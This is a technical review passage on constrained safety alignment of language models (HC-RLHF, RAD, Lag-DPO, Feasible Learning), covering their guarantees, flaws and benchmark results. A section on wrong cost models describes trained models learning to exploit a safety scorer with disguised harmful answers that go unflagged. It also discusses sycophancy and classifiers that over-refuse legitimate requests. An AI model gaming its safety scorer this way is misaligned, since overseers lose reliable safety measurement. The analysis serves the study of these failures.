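The developer first sets some prompts aside, then trains the model under a pessimistic constraint that requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. Finally, the model answers the reserved prompts, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which is also a sensible result when the threshold is impossible to meet.

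Suppose the limit is 0, and the test answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10. The model passes with 4,000 answers, because the upper bound at 90% confidence is about −0.10, but fails with 1,000, because the bound rises to about +0.11.

Under the theorem, the probability that the procedure returns a model over the limit is at most $\delta$, which is 10% in this example. This assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. A model that passes is not necessarily 90% likely to be safe. If training only produced models slightly over the limit, up to one in ten would pass, and all of those would be unsafe. Retraining until a model passes weakens the guarantee further. After ten attempts, each with fresh test prompts, the chance of releasing an unsafe model could reach 65%.

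In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at a $\delta$ of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty successes rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just below $\delta$. But every model passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe models.

Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the strictest two, −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The pessimistic constraint probably explains much of the difference between the methods, because it trains the model to a stricter limit.

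HC-RLHF still controls only an average. A phone model with harmlessness slightly above 1 would pass given enough test answers, even though more than half its answers would be full instructions. The developer could avoid this by using the same statistical method to test the share of unsafe answers instead of the average cost.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

RAD, the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* by Chittepu and colleagues, compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. It builds on first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model exceeds any given cost level no more often than the reference model does. In the phone example, strict dominance would let the trained model give full instructions at most a third of the time and require it to refuse at least a third of the time, so its helpfulness could never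 exceed the reference model's 1.33. Strict dominance is therefore very demanding when the most helpful answers are also the most harmful.

RAD trains with a looser requirement. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a model's answers do not exceed. RAD adds up the improvements across these quantiles and requires the total to reach $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1\max\{0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

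The formula ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose every reference answer has a cost of 0, while half of the trained model's answers have a cost of −30 and the other half a cost of 5. The integral is 15, which exceeds the $\kappa$ of 10 used in the experiments, although half the answers are now more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the trained model improves by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse. They say quantiles that get worse typically disappear as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

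RAD's constraint is weaker than the corresponding constraint on the average. The reduction in average cost equals the integral, which is the total by which some quantiles improved, minus the total by which others got worse. Any model that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ therefore satisfies RAD's constraint. To enforce dominance, a developer would also have to limit how much the other quantiles get worse.

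RAD becomes more useful when it gives more weight to the most harmful answers. One such weighting, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only a chosen share of answers, such as the worst 10%. Safe refusals then can't offset the harmful answers within that share. In the phone example, CVaR at 10% wouldn't improve at all until full instructions fell below 10% of answers.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs for each weighting. They used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe answers on BeaverTails, and GPT-4o-mini to compare answers on HarmBench.

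| Weighting of the costs | Safe answers | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around a single quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Safe RLHF gave 93% safe answers, slightly more than RAD with equal weights, as one might expect from RAD's weaker constraint. The tail-heavy versions of RAD did better. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers, which is the intended tradeoff. It was also less helpful, whereas the exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, most differences were within the variation between runs, and the exponential and power versions had the clearest advantage.

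### When the cost model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, which can be badly wrong. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this harmless answer as unsafe, apparently because of words about lock-picking. They also blame the way the model learns from comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer below another can push the lower-ranked answer's score into the unsafe range.

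Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the phone model has another answer that gives full instructions, worded so that the cost model rates its harmlessness as 3 when it is really 0. The answer's helpfulness is 3. The reference model gives it 1% of the time and each of the other three answers 33% of the time.

With a floor of 1 on average harmlessness and a beta of 1, the disguised answer rises to about 11% of responses. The measured average is 1, but the true average is 0.68. RePO does no better, because it trains the disguised answer for helpfulness alone, as if it were safe. It eliminates ordinary instructions, but disguised ones make up 14% of the responses. At a beta of 0.1, RePO's best policy gives disguised instructions almost every time, and the cost model flags no violations.

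Each method would fail differently here. The optimistic method would converge reliably to the wrong policy, and the fixed penalty would stay at zero. HC-RLHF would certify the model because its theorem bounds the average score. More test answers would only make the estimate of that average more precise. HC-RLHF's threshold is also hard to interpret because its cost model, like LARA's, is trained only on comparisons.

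If the cost model ranks all answers correctly but distorts the distances between them, true dominance still holds, whereas an average could change from safe to unsafe. RAD's actual constraint loses this advantage because $\kappa$ depends on those distances. No version helps if the ranking itself is wrong, as it is for the disguised answer.

Pandit and colleagues try to fix the cost model instead. They train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels rather than comparisons, and report about 92% agreement with human judgments. The model being trained can still learn to exploit the classifier's remaining errors. They also label any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user intends, so a model trained against this classifier may refuse some legitimate requests. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* suggests training against the worst scoring function within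 a set distance of the estimated one as another precaution. This helps only if the true function lies within that distance, which nobody can check from the scores alone.

A final test with human labels would address the problem more directly. If people judge 300 randomly chosen answers and find none unsafe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to similar prompts are unsafe by their standards. This calculation doesn't use the cost model, so the result doesn't depend on whether that model scores disguised answers correctly.

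## Tolerances: keeping every dimension within bounds

Most of the constrained methods so far maximise one objective, usually helpfulness, and set thresholds for the others. That suits a safety requirement, but there is no obvious reason to prioritise, say, empathy over creativity, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues, whose four-dimensional scores appeared earlier, propose treating all the dimensions alike. Their method, Lagrangian Partially-Ordered DPO (Lag-DPO), uses a separate DPO loss for each of anti-sycophancy, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity, and is designed to keep every loss below a tolerance during training.

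### Pairs that differ in one dimension

To compute separate losses, the developer has to know why each response was rejected, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record. Wang and colleagues therefore built PersonaKnob, a dataset in which each item contains a prompt, one preferred response and two to four rejected ones, each of which fails on a different, known dimension. The preferred response must be better than each rejected response on the dimension where that response fails, and at least as good on the others.

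Given a set of dimensions, a language model invented a situation that called for all of them, and then models wrote the preferred response and the faulty ones. The work was split at random among GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 so that no single model's habits would dominate. After an automated check, four graduate students reviewed 1,700 items and accepted 91%, which left 1,331 for training and 220 for testing. A student later audited a sample of the accepted items and found faulty comparisons in 4.9% of them, such as a rejected response that failed more than one dimension or hardly differed from the preferred one.

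The dataset is small. About 55% of the items involve two dimensions, 36% three and 9% all four, so the training set has roughly 3,400 pairs, or about 850 per dimension if they are evenly spread. One response wins every comparison in an item, so the data contain no real trade-offs, such as a case in which the model can only be truthful by being less comforting. This makes it much easier to satisfy four constraints at once.

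### The loss and the multipliers

Let $\mathcal{L}_d$ be the average DPO loss on the pairs for dimension $d$, and $\epsilon_d$ the tolerance. Lag-DPO minimises the sum of the losses subject to $\mathcal{L}_d\le\epsilon_d$ for every dimension. The Lagrangian is

$$\sum_d(1+\lambda_d)\,\mathcal{L}_d-\sum_d\lambda_d\,\epsilon_d,\qquad \lambda_d\ge0.$$

Each dimension has a basic weight of 1, and its multiplier adds to that. Training therefore keeps pushing a loss down after it has met its tolerance, but without the extra pressure. In the main text, the multiplier changes after each batch by the rule

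$$\lambda_d\leftarrow\min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\;\max\{0,\;\lambda_d+\eta\,(\mathcal{L}_d-\epsilon_d)\}\big\}.$$

Wang and colleagues set every tolerance to 0.5, the step size $\eta$ to 0.01 and the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ to 10. They trained for three passes over the data with a batch size of 16.

The step-by-step algorithm in their appendix has a different rule:

$$\lambda_d\leftarrow\min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda_d+\eta\,\max\{0,\;\mathcal{L}_d-\epsilon_d\}\big\}.$$

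Under the appendix rule, a multiplier can rise but never fall. Suppose a dimension's loss alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 from batch to batch, so that its average exactly meets the tolerance. The multiplier never exceeds 0.002 under the rule in the main text, but noise alone raises it to 0.25 after 250 batches under the appendix rule. The paper doesn't say which rule produced its results. The claim that multipliers shrink once a dimension is within tolerance, which is supposed to prevent over-optimisation, is true only of the rule in the main text.

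### What a tolerance requires

If the loss on a single pair is $\epsilon$, the trained model's margin is $-\ln(e^{\epsilon}-1)$, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-\epsilon}$ that the preferred response wins.

| Tolerance | Margin at the tolerance | Implied chance that the preferred response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 1.51 | 82% |
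| 0 | infinite | 100% |

Training starts at a loss of 0.693, so a tolerance of 0.8 is already met and only matters if a dimension gets noticeably worse. No model can meet a tolerance of 0 with finite margins. A tolerance of 0.5 requires some improvement, but how much depends on beta, which Wang and colleagues do not state. The odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have to rise by a factor of about 1.5 if beta is 1, and about 76 if beta is 0.1.

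These figures apply to single pairs, but the constraint limits only the average loss. If half the pairs have a loss of 0.1 and the other half a loss of 0.9, the dimension is exactly at its tolerance of 0.5. But the margin on the second half is −0.38, so training has moved the model towards the wrong response on those pairs.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee a high score on the dimension. Suppose a developer uses the phone answers and ignores PersonaKnob's rule that the preferred response must be at least as good on the other dimensions. The cautious partial answer (B) is better than full instructions (A) on harmlessness and better than refusal (C) on helpfulness. If all three start out equally likely and beta is 1, both losses fall to 0.5 when B has a probability of 44% and the others 28% each. By then, average helpfulness and average harmlessness have each fallen from 1.33 to 1.28. With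 more training, both losses approach zero and both averages fall toward 1.

PersonaKnob's rule excludes this case, but likelihood displacement could still occur while every loss stays within its tolerance. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the pairs with the most similar responses caused the displacement. PersonaKnob may contain many such pairs, because its rejected responses are supposed to match the preferred one on all but one dimension.

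### How large the multipliers can get

Wang and colleagues do not report the values their multipliers reached, but we can estimate them roughly from the settings. Three passes over 1,331 items in batches of 16 take about 250 steps. If the model learns nothing about a dimension, the loss stays at 0.693, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.193. The multiplier then rises by 0.00193 per step and ends at about 0.48. If the loss falls steadily from 0.693 to 0.5 over the whole run, the multiplier ends at about 0.24. If the batch size of 16 applies to each of the four GPUs separately, there are only a quarter as many steps, and the multiplier reaches only about 0.12 even when the model learns nothing about the dimension.

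The most neglected dimension therefore has a weight of about 1.5, compared with 1 for a dimension that was always within its tolerance. DPO's own weighting has a larger effect. Leaving out beta, it lowers a pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.18 as the pair's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.2. The cap of 10 has no effect, because a multiplier could reach it only if the loss averaged about 4.5.

The multipliers may not change the final result of training either. The objective already sums all four losses, and every comparison for a prompt has the same preferred response. A large network trained for long enough with equal weights could probably push all the training losses below 0.5. In that case Lag-DPO and equal-weight DPO would differ only in the path training takes, as with clipped CAGrad, although a 250-step run may stop well before the two methods' results match.

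### Results on Llama and Qwen

Two of the comparison methods use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on four existing single-dimension datasets and the other on those plus PersonaKnob. Averaged DPO trains on the same pairs as Lag-DPO but gives each dimension's loss the same weight throughout training. The scores are calibrated log-odds from two automated judges. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they were as follows.

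| Method | Anti-sycophancy | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.78 | −2.52 | 2.94 | 0.48 |
| SFT, existing data | 2.02 | 1.95 | −2.30 | 2.03 |
| SFT, with PersonaKnob | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.88 | −0.62 |
| Averaged DPO | −4.81 | −6.58 | 3.19 | 5.00 |
| PCGrad with DPO | 4.31 | 1.59 | 3.80 | −1.82 |
| SACPO | 0.81 | 0.89 | −3.65 | 3.36 |
| MODPO | 3.21 | 2.48 | −0.91 | 2.75 |
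| Safe RLHF | 4.22 | −1.11 | 4.20 | −1.28 |
| Lag-DPO | 4.98 | 2.16 | 4.43 | 3.92 |

The results with Qwen3-4B-Instruct were these.

| Method | Anti-sycophancy | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.94 | −2.42 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| SFT, existing data | −7.17 | 5.29 | 6.23 | −0.84 |
| SFT, with PersonaKnob | −2.82 | 4.54 | 3.18 | 3.52 |
| Averaged DPO | 15.20 | −3.35 | 3.82 | 2.16 |
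| PCGrad with DPO | −3.02 | 4.42 | 4.52 | 2.28 |
| SACPO | 4.81 | 6.68 | −3.74 | 3.08 |
| MODPO | 6.87 | 1.74 | 4.10 | 3.12 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.46 | 12.30 | 3.82 | 3.47 |
| Lag-DPO | 14.54 | 13.05 | 4.89 | 3.98 |

Lag-DPO raised all four scores with both models, and all of them ended above zero, so no dimension collapsed under either definition. No other method achieved this with Llama, but Safe RLHF and MODPO also did with Qwen, which weakens the claim that rival methods systematically collapse. Safe RLHF's lowest score with Qwen is 3.47, not far below Lag-DPO's 3.98.

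Safe RLHF's failure with Llama may come partly from how it was set up. Wang and colleagues combined empathy and creativity into the objective, and anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness into a single constraint. Both averages ended above zero, at 1.46 and 1.55, but one dimension in each pair ended below zero. Giving Safe RLHF a separate constraint for each dimension would have made a fairer test of Lag-DPO's tolerances.

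The closest comparison is with averaged DPO, which uses the same pairs and the same type of loss. Adding multipliers raised trustworthiness from −6.58 to 2.16 with Llama and from −3.35 to 13.05 with Qwen. These are large effects for multipliers that probably stayed below 0.5.

The preferred responses in PersonaKnob are also meant to show much the same behaviour that the grading criteria reward, such as signalling uncertainty, so a model can score well by learning the pattern of those responses.

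### Tests outside the training data

Wang and colleagues addressed this with two existing tests, which they ran only on the Qwen models. SycophancyEval pairs a factual question with a wrong opinion and measures how often the model adopts that opinion. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process.

| Method | Adopts the wrong opinion | Refuses unsafe prompts | Answers safe prompts |
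|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.2% | 38.0% | 95.0% |
| SFT, existing data | 97.6% | 33.0% | 97.0% |
| SFT, with PersonaKnob | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% |
| Averaged DPO | 89.4% | 36.0% | 97.1% |
| PCGrad with DPO | 89.6% | 37.0% | 95.2% |
| SACPO | 97.4% | 62.0% | 95.0% |
| MODPO | 96.2% | 59.5% | 95.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 87.8% | 47.9% | 98.0% |
| Lag-DPO | 54.2% | 64.3% | 98.0% |

This is the best evidence for Lag-DPO. It was the only method that made the model less sycophantic, and the improvement was large, although the model still adopted the user's wrong opinion more than half the time. The model also refused many more unsafe prompts without refusing more safe ones. Lag-DPO's lead over SACPO in refusals is only 2.3 percentage points, or about five prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

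The same table gives reason to doubt the calibrated scores. Averaged DPO had the highest anti-sycophancy score of any Qwen model, 15.20, yet it adopted the wrong opinion slightly more often than the untrained model did. Lag-DPO had nearly the same score, 14.54, but its sycophancy rate was 35 points lower. A model can apparently meet the anti-sycophancy criteria, which require some disagreement or mention of risk, while still giving in on a factual question.

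One published example shows the behaviour Wang and colleagues want. A user asks for praise and a press script for an app that costs $99 a month and displays a blank screen. The original Qwen model calls the user a visionary, and the averaged-DPO model repeats that the product is genius. The Lag-DPO model does not flatter the user, warns that customers will be sceptical of the price, and writes a truthful script. Lag-DPO also matched or exceeded the other methods on MMLU and BBH, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the change in manner did not noticeably reduce its general ability.

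### Changing the tolerance and the step size

Wang and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with other settings. The last column gives the multiplier a dimension would reach if its loss stayed at 0.693 for 250 steps, calculated as before.

| Setting | Anti-sycophancy | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity | Multiplier if loss stays at 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.5, step size 0.01 | 14.54 | 13.05 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 0.48 |
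| Tolerance 0 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 3.09 | 2.31 | 1.73 |
| Tolerance 0.8 | 13.47 | −4.10 | 3.24 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Step size 0.001 | 4.51 | 4.80 | 3.24 | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Step size 0.1 | −2.05 | 11.62 | 3.04 | 3.51 | 4.83 |
| Averaged DPO | 15.20 | −3.35 | 3.82 | 2.16 | none |

With a tolerance of 0.8, the multipliers should stay near zero and the method should behave like averaged DPO. It roughly does, with all four scores within 1.8 points of averaged DPO's, and trustworthiness collapses again.

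With a step size of 0.001, the method should also behave like averaged DPO, since a weight of 1.05 is hardly different from 1. Even a multiplier of 0.5 would require an average loss of 2.5. Yet anti-sycophancy is 10.7 points lower than with averaged DPO, and trustworthiness is 8.1 points higher. The calibration may exaggerate the anti-sycophancy gap, because it gives extreme scores to models that pass nearly every criterion. The trustworthiness gap is harder to dismiss, because it corresponds to a rise from 3% to 99% in the chance that a typical response passes an average criterion.

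Variation between training runs is one possible explanation. If the order of the data or another random choice can move trustworthiness by 8 points, each method needs several runs before comparisons between methods are informative. The reported standard errors don't measure this variation. Wang and colleagues treat the larger standard errors at a step size of 0.1 as a sign of unstable training, but the standard errors for anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness are also about 1 at the default setting.

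The code may also differ from the published algorithm. If it updated the multipliers after every item instead of every batch, a loss stuck at 0.693 would raise its multiplier to 7.7 at the default step size and to 0.77 at the smallest. That would help explain both the strong effect of Lag-DPO and the difference at a step size of 0.001, while still leaving the multipliers near zero at a tolerance of 0.8. Publishing the multipliers and the four losses throughout training would settle the question.

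The defaults are also puzzling. According to the paper, the tolerance of 0.5 and step size of 0.01 "follow from the Lagrangian structure" rather than from tuning, but the Lagrangian determines neither number. The paper also describes 0.01 as a tenth of the model's own learning rate, which would make that rate 0.1. This is thousands of times higher than is usual for this kind of training, so the description is probably a mistake.

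The paper is a preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently. Its central result is encouraging because the same settings worked on two different models, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain until somebody repeats the runs.

### Does a longer gradient mean faster progress?

Wang and colleagues support Lag-DPO with an argument about convergence. It considers two losses whose gradients have the same length $G$ and partly oppose each other, with an inner product of $-\rho G^2$. Averaging the losses gives a gradient with a squared length of

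$$\tfrac12\,G^2(1-\rho),$$

which approaches zero as the conflict $\rho$ approaches 1. Suppose the first loss exceeds its tolerance and has a multiplier of $\lambda$, while the second is within its tolerance and has none. The squared length of Lag-DPO's gradient is then

$$G^2\big[(1+\lambda)^2+1-2\rho(1+\lambda)\big].$$

This grows with $\lambda$, and they conclude that Lag-DPO makes more progress per step and avoids the cancellation.

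Some of the advantage arises because Lag-DPO adds the two losses while averaged DPO halves their sum, which makes the second expression four times the first even with $\lambda=0$. More importantly, the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect on the step. With plain gradient descent, the gradient's length would matter, but a loss with larger weights also curves more sharply and needs a smaller learning rate, which cancels much of the gain.

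The multiplier mainly changes the direction of the step. For steps of the same length, with $G=1$ and a conflict of 0.5, the two losses improve at these rates.

| Multiplier on the first loss | First loss (outside its tolerance) | Second loss (within its tolerance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.43 |

A multiplier above 1 makes the satisfied dimension worse. Constraints are supposed to work this way, since the satisfied dimension has room to spare and its own multiplier will rise if it leaves the tolerance. But this transfers progress from one dimension to the other, which contradicts the argument that both make extra progress.

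The top row also shows that equal weights improve both losses at the same rate in this setting. Equal weights cause harm only if one gradient is considerably longer than the other, and here the two are assumed to have equal length. The argument therefore doesn't explain why averaged DPO collapsed in the experiments or why Lag-DPO did not.

The paper takes 0.5 as a typical conflict because several pairs of dimensions had correlations of about −0.5. Those correlations come from GPT-4o's scores under six different prompts, so they are weak evidence about the angle between gradients in Llama or Qwen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an indicative scaling argument, not a formal convergence bound.

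### A tolerance for every example

*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) requires the loss on each training example to stay below $\epsilon$, with one multiplier per example, and has no objective to minimize. Easy pairs therefore can't compensate for hard ones, as they can under Lag-DPO's averages.

In Feasible Learning, the multipliers are the only weights. They start at zero and can rise or fall. Even small multipliers have a strong effect, because an example with a multiplier of 0.2 counts ten times as much as one with 0.02, whereas in Lag-DPO the same multipliers would give weights of 1.2 and 1.02. An example whose multiplier has returned to zero no longer influences training, and its loss can stay near the tolerance instead of falling towards zero. In practice the loss often falls further, because the multiplier takes time to come down and because improving other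 examples may improve this one too.

Ramirez and colleagues tested Feasible Learning with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using 12,859 preference pairs. On held-out pairs, the method produced fewer very high losses than ordinary DPO, and its average loss on the worst pairs was lower regardless of what share of pairs counted as worst. Ordinary DPO produced more very low losses. One would hope for this trade-off from a tolerance, since the model gives up some confidence on easy pairs but makes fewer bad mistakes on hard ones. The test measured only losses, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

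Setting a tolerance for every example does not guarantee that every example will meet it. In one image classification task, the tolerance was a loss of 0.51, which requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 60%. Test accuracy was 92%, against 93% for ordinary training, but the worst loss on the training images was about 5, nearly ten times the tolerance. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) explains that, in general, multiplier methods can approach the best value of the objective even in non-convex problems, but they cannot guarantee that the model they produce meets the constraints.

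### Relaxing a tolerance during training

When some examples cannot meet the tolerance, their multipliers keep growing. Ramirez and colleagues created this situation by requiring a network to predict ages from photographs with zero error, although the dataset contained duplicate photographs with different ages. Mean squared error on test data was 0.47, compared with 0.42 under ordinary training. Adding slack to each constraint, with a quadratic penalty as in the earlier example of impossible thresholds, lowered the error to between 0.37 and 0.44, depending on the penalty.

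With a quadratic charge, the best multiplier for a given loss has a simple form. If $c$ sets the size of the charge, it is

$$\lambda_d=c\,\max\{0,\;\mathcal{L}_d-\epsilon_d\}.$$

In Lag-DPO with $c = 5$, this would give a dimension stuck at a loss of 0.693 a weight of 1.97. The weight would depend on the current loss rather than the number of training steps, and it would return to 1 once the dimension met its tolerance. Nobody seems to have tried this on several preference dimensions. Substituting the formula directly into the loss may also cause numerical instability, which is how Ramirez and colleagues explain this version's test accuracy of only 88% in the image task. They recommend updating the multipliers gradually instead.

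The idea of letting training choose the slack comes from *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023). The method relaxes each requirement according to how much it affects performance. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which applies the method to forecasts, explains that the relaxation stops when loosening a constraint slightly further would improve the objective by exactly as much as it would increase the penalty for relaxing it. Hounie and colleagues proved approximation and generalisation guarantees. They tested the method on image classification and on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, but not on language models.

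The form of the penalty on slack determines which constraints are loosened. A quadratic penalty loosens every active constraint a little. A penalty proportional to the slack leaves most constraints intact and loosens a few as far as necessary, and *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to capping the multipliers. Lag-DPO's cap of 10 therefore loosens any tolerance that would need a multiplier above 10 to enforce, though on the estimate above no multiplier comes close to that.

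Automatic relaxation gives the most slack to the dimension that conflicts most with the others, which is often the one the developer added the constraint to protect. Suppose two dimensions each have a tolerance of 0.5, their constraints need multipliers of 0.2 and 2, and $c$ is 10. The slack on each is its multiplier divided by $c$, so the tolerances become 0.52 and 0.70. The second is now above the starting loss of 0.693, so the model no longer has to improve on that dimension.

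This may be acceptable for creativity, where a developer might be glad to learn that the target required too much sacrifice on other dimensions. For a dimension that must not slip, the developer can set a higher penalty for loosening the tolerance. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a constraint on each example. In its method, raising the penalty makes the constraints stricter and, in the limit, restores the original ones. The multiplier can then grow without bound again if the tolerance is impossible to meet.
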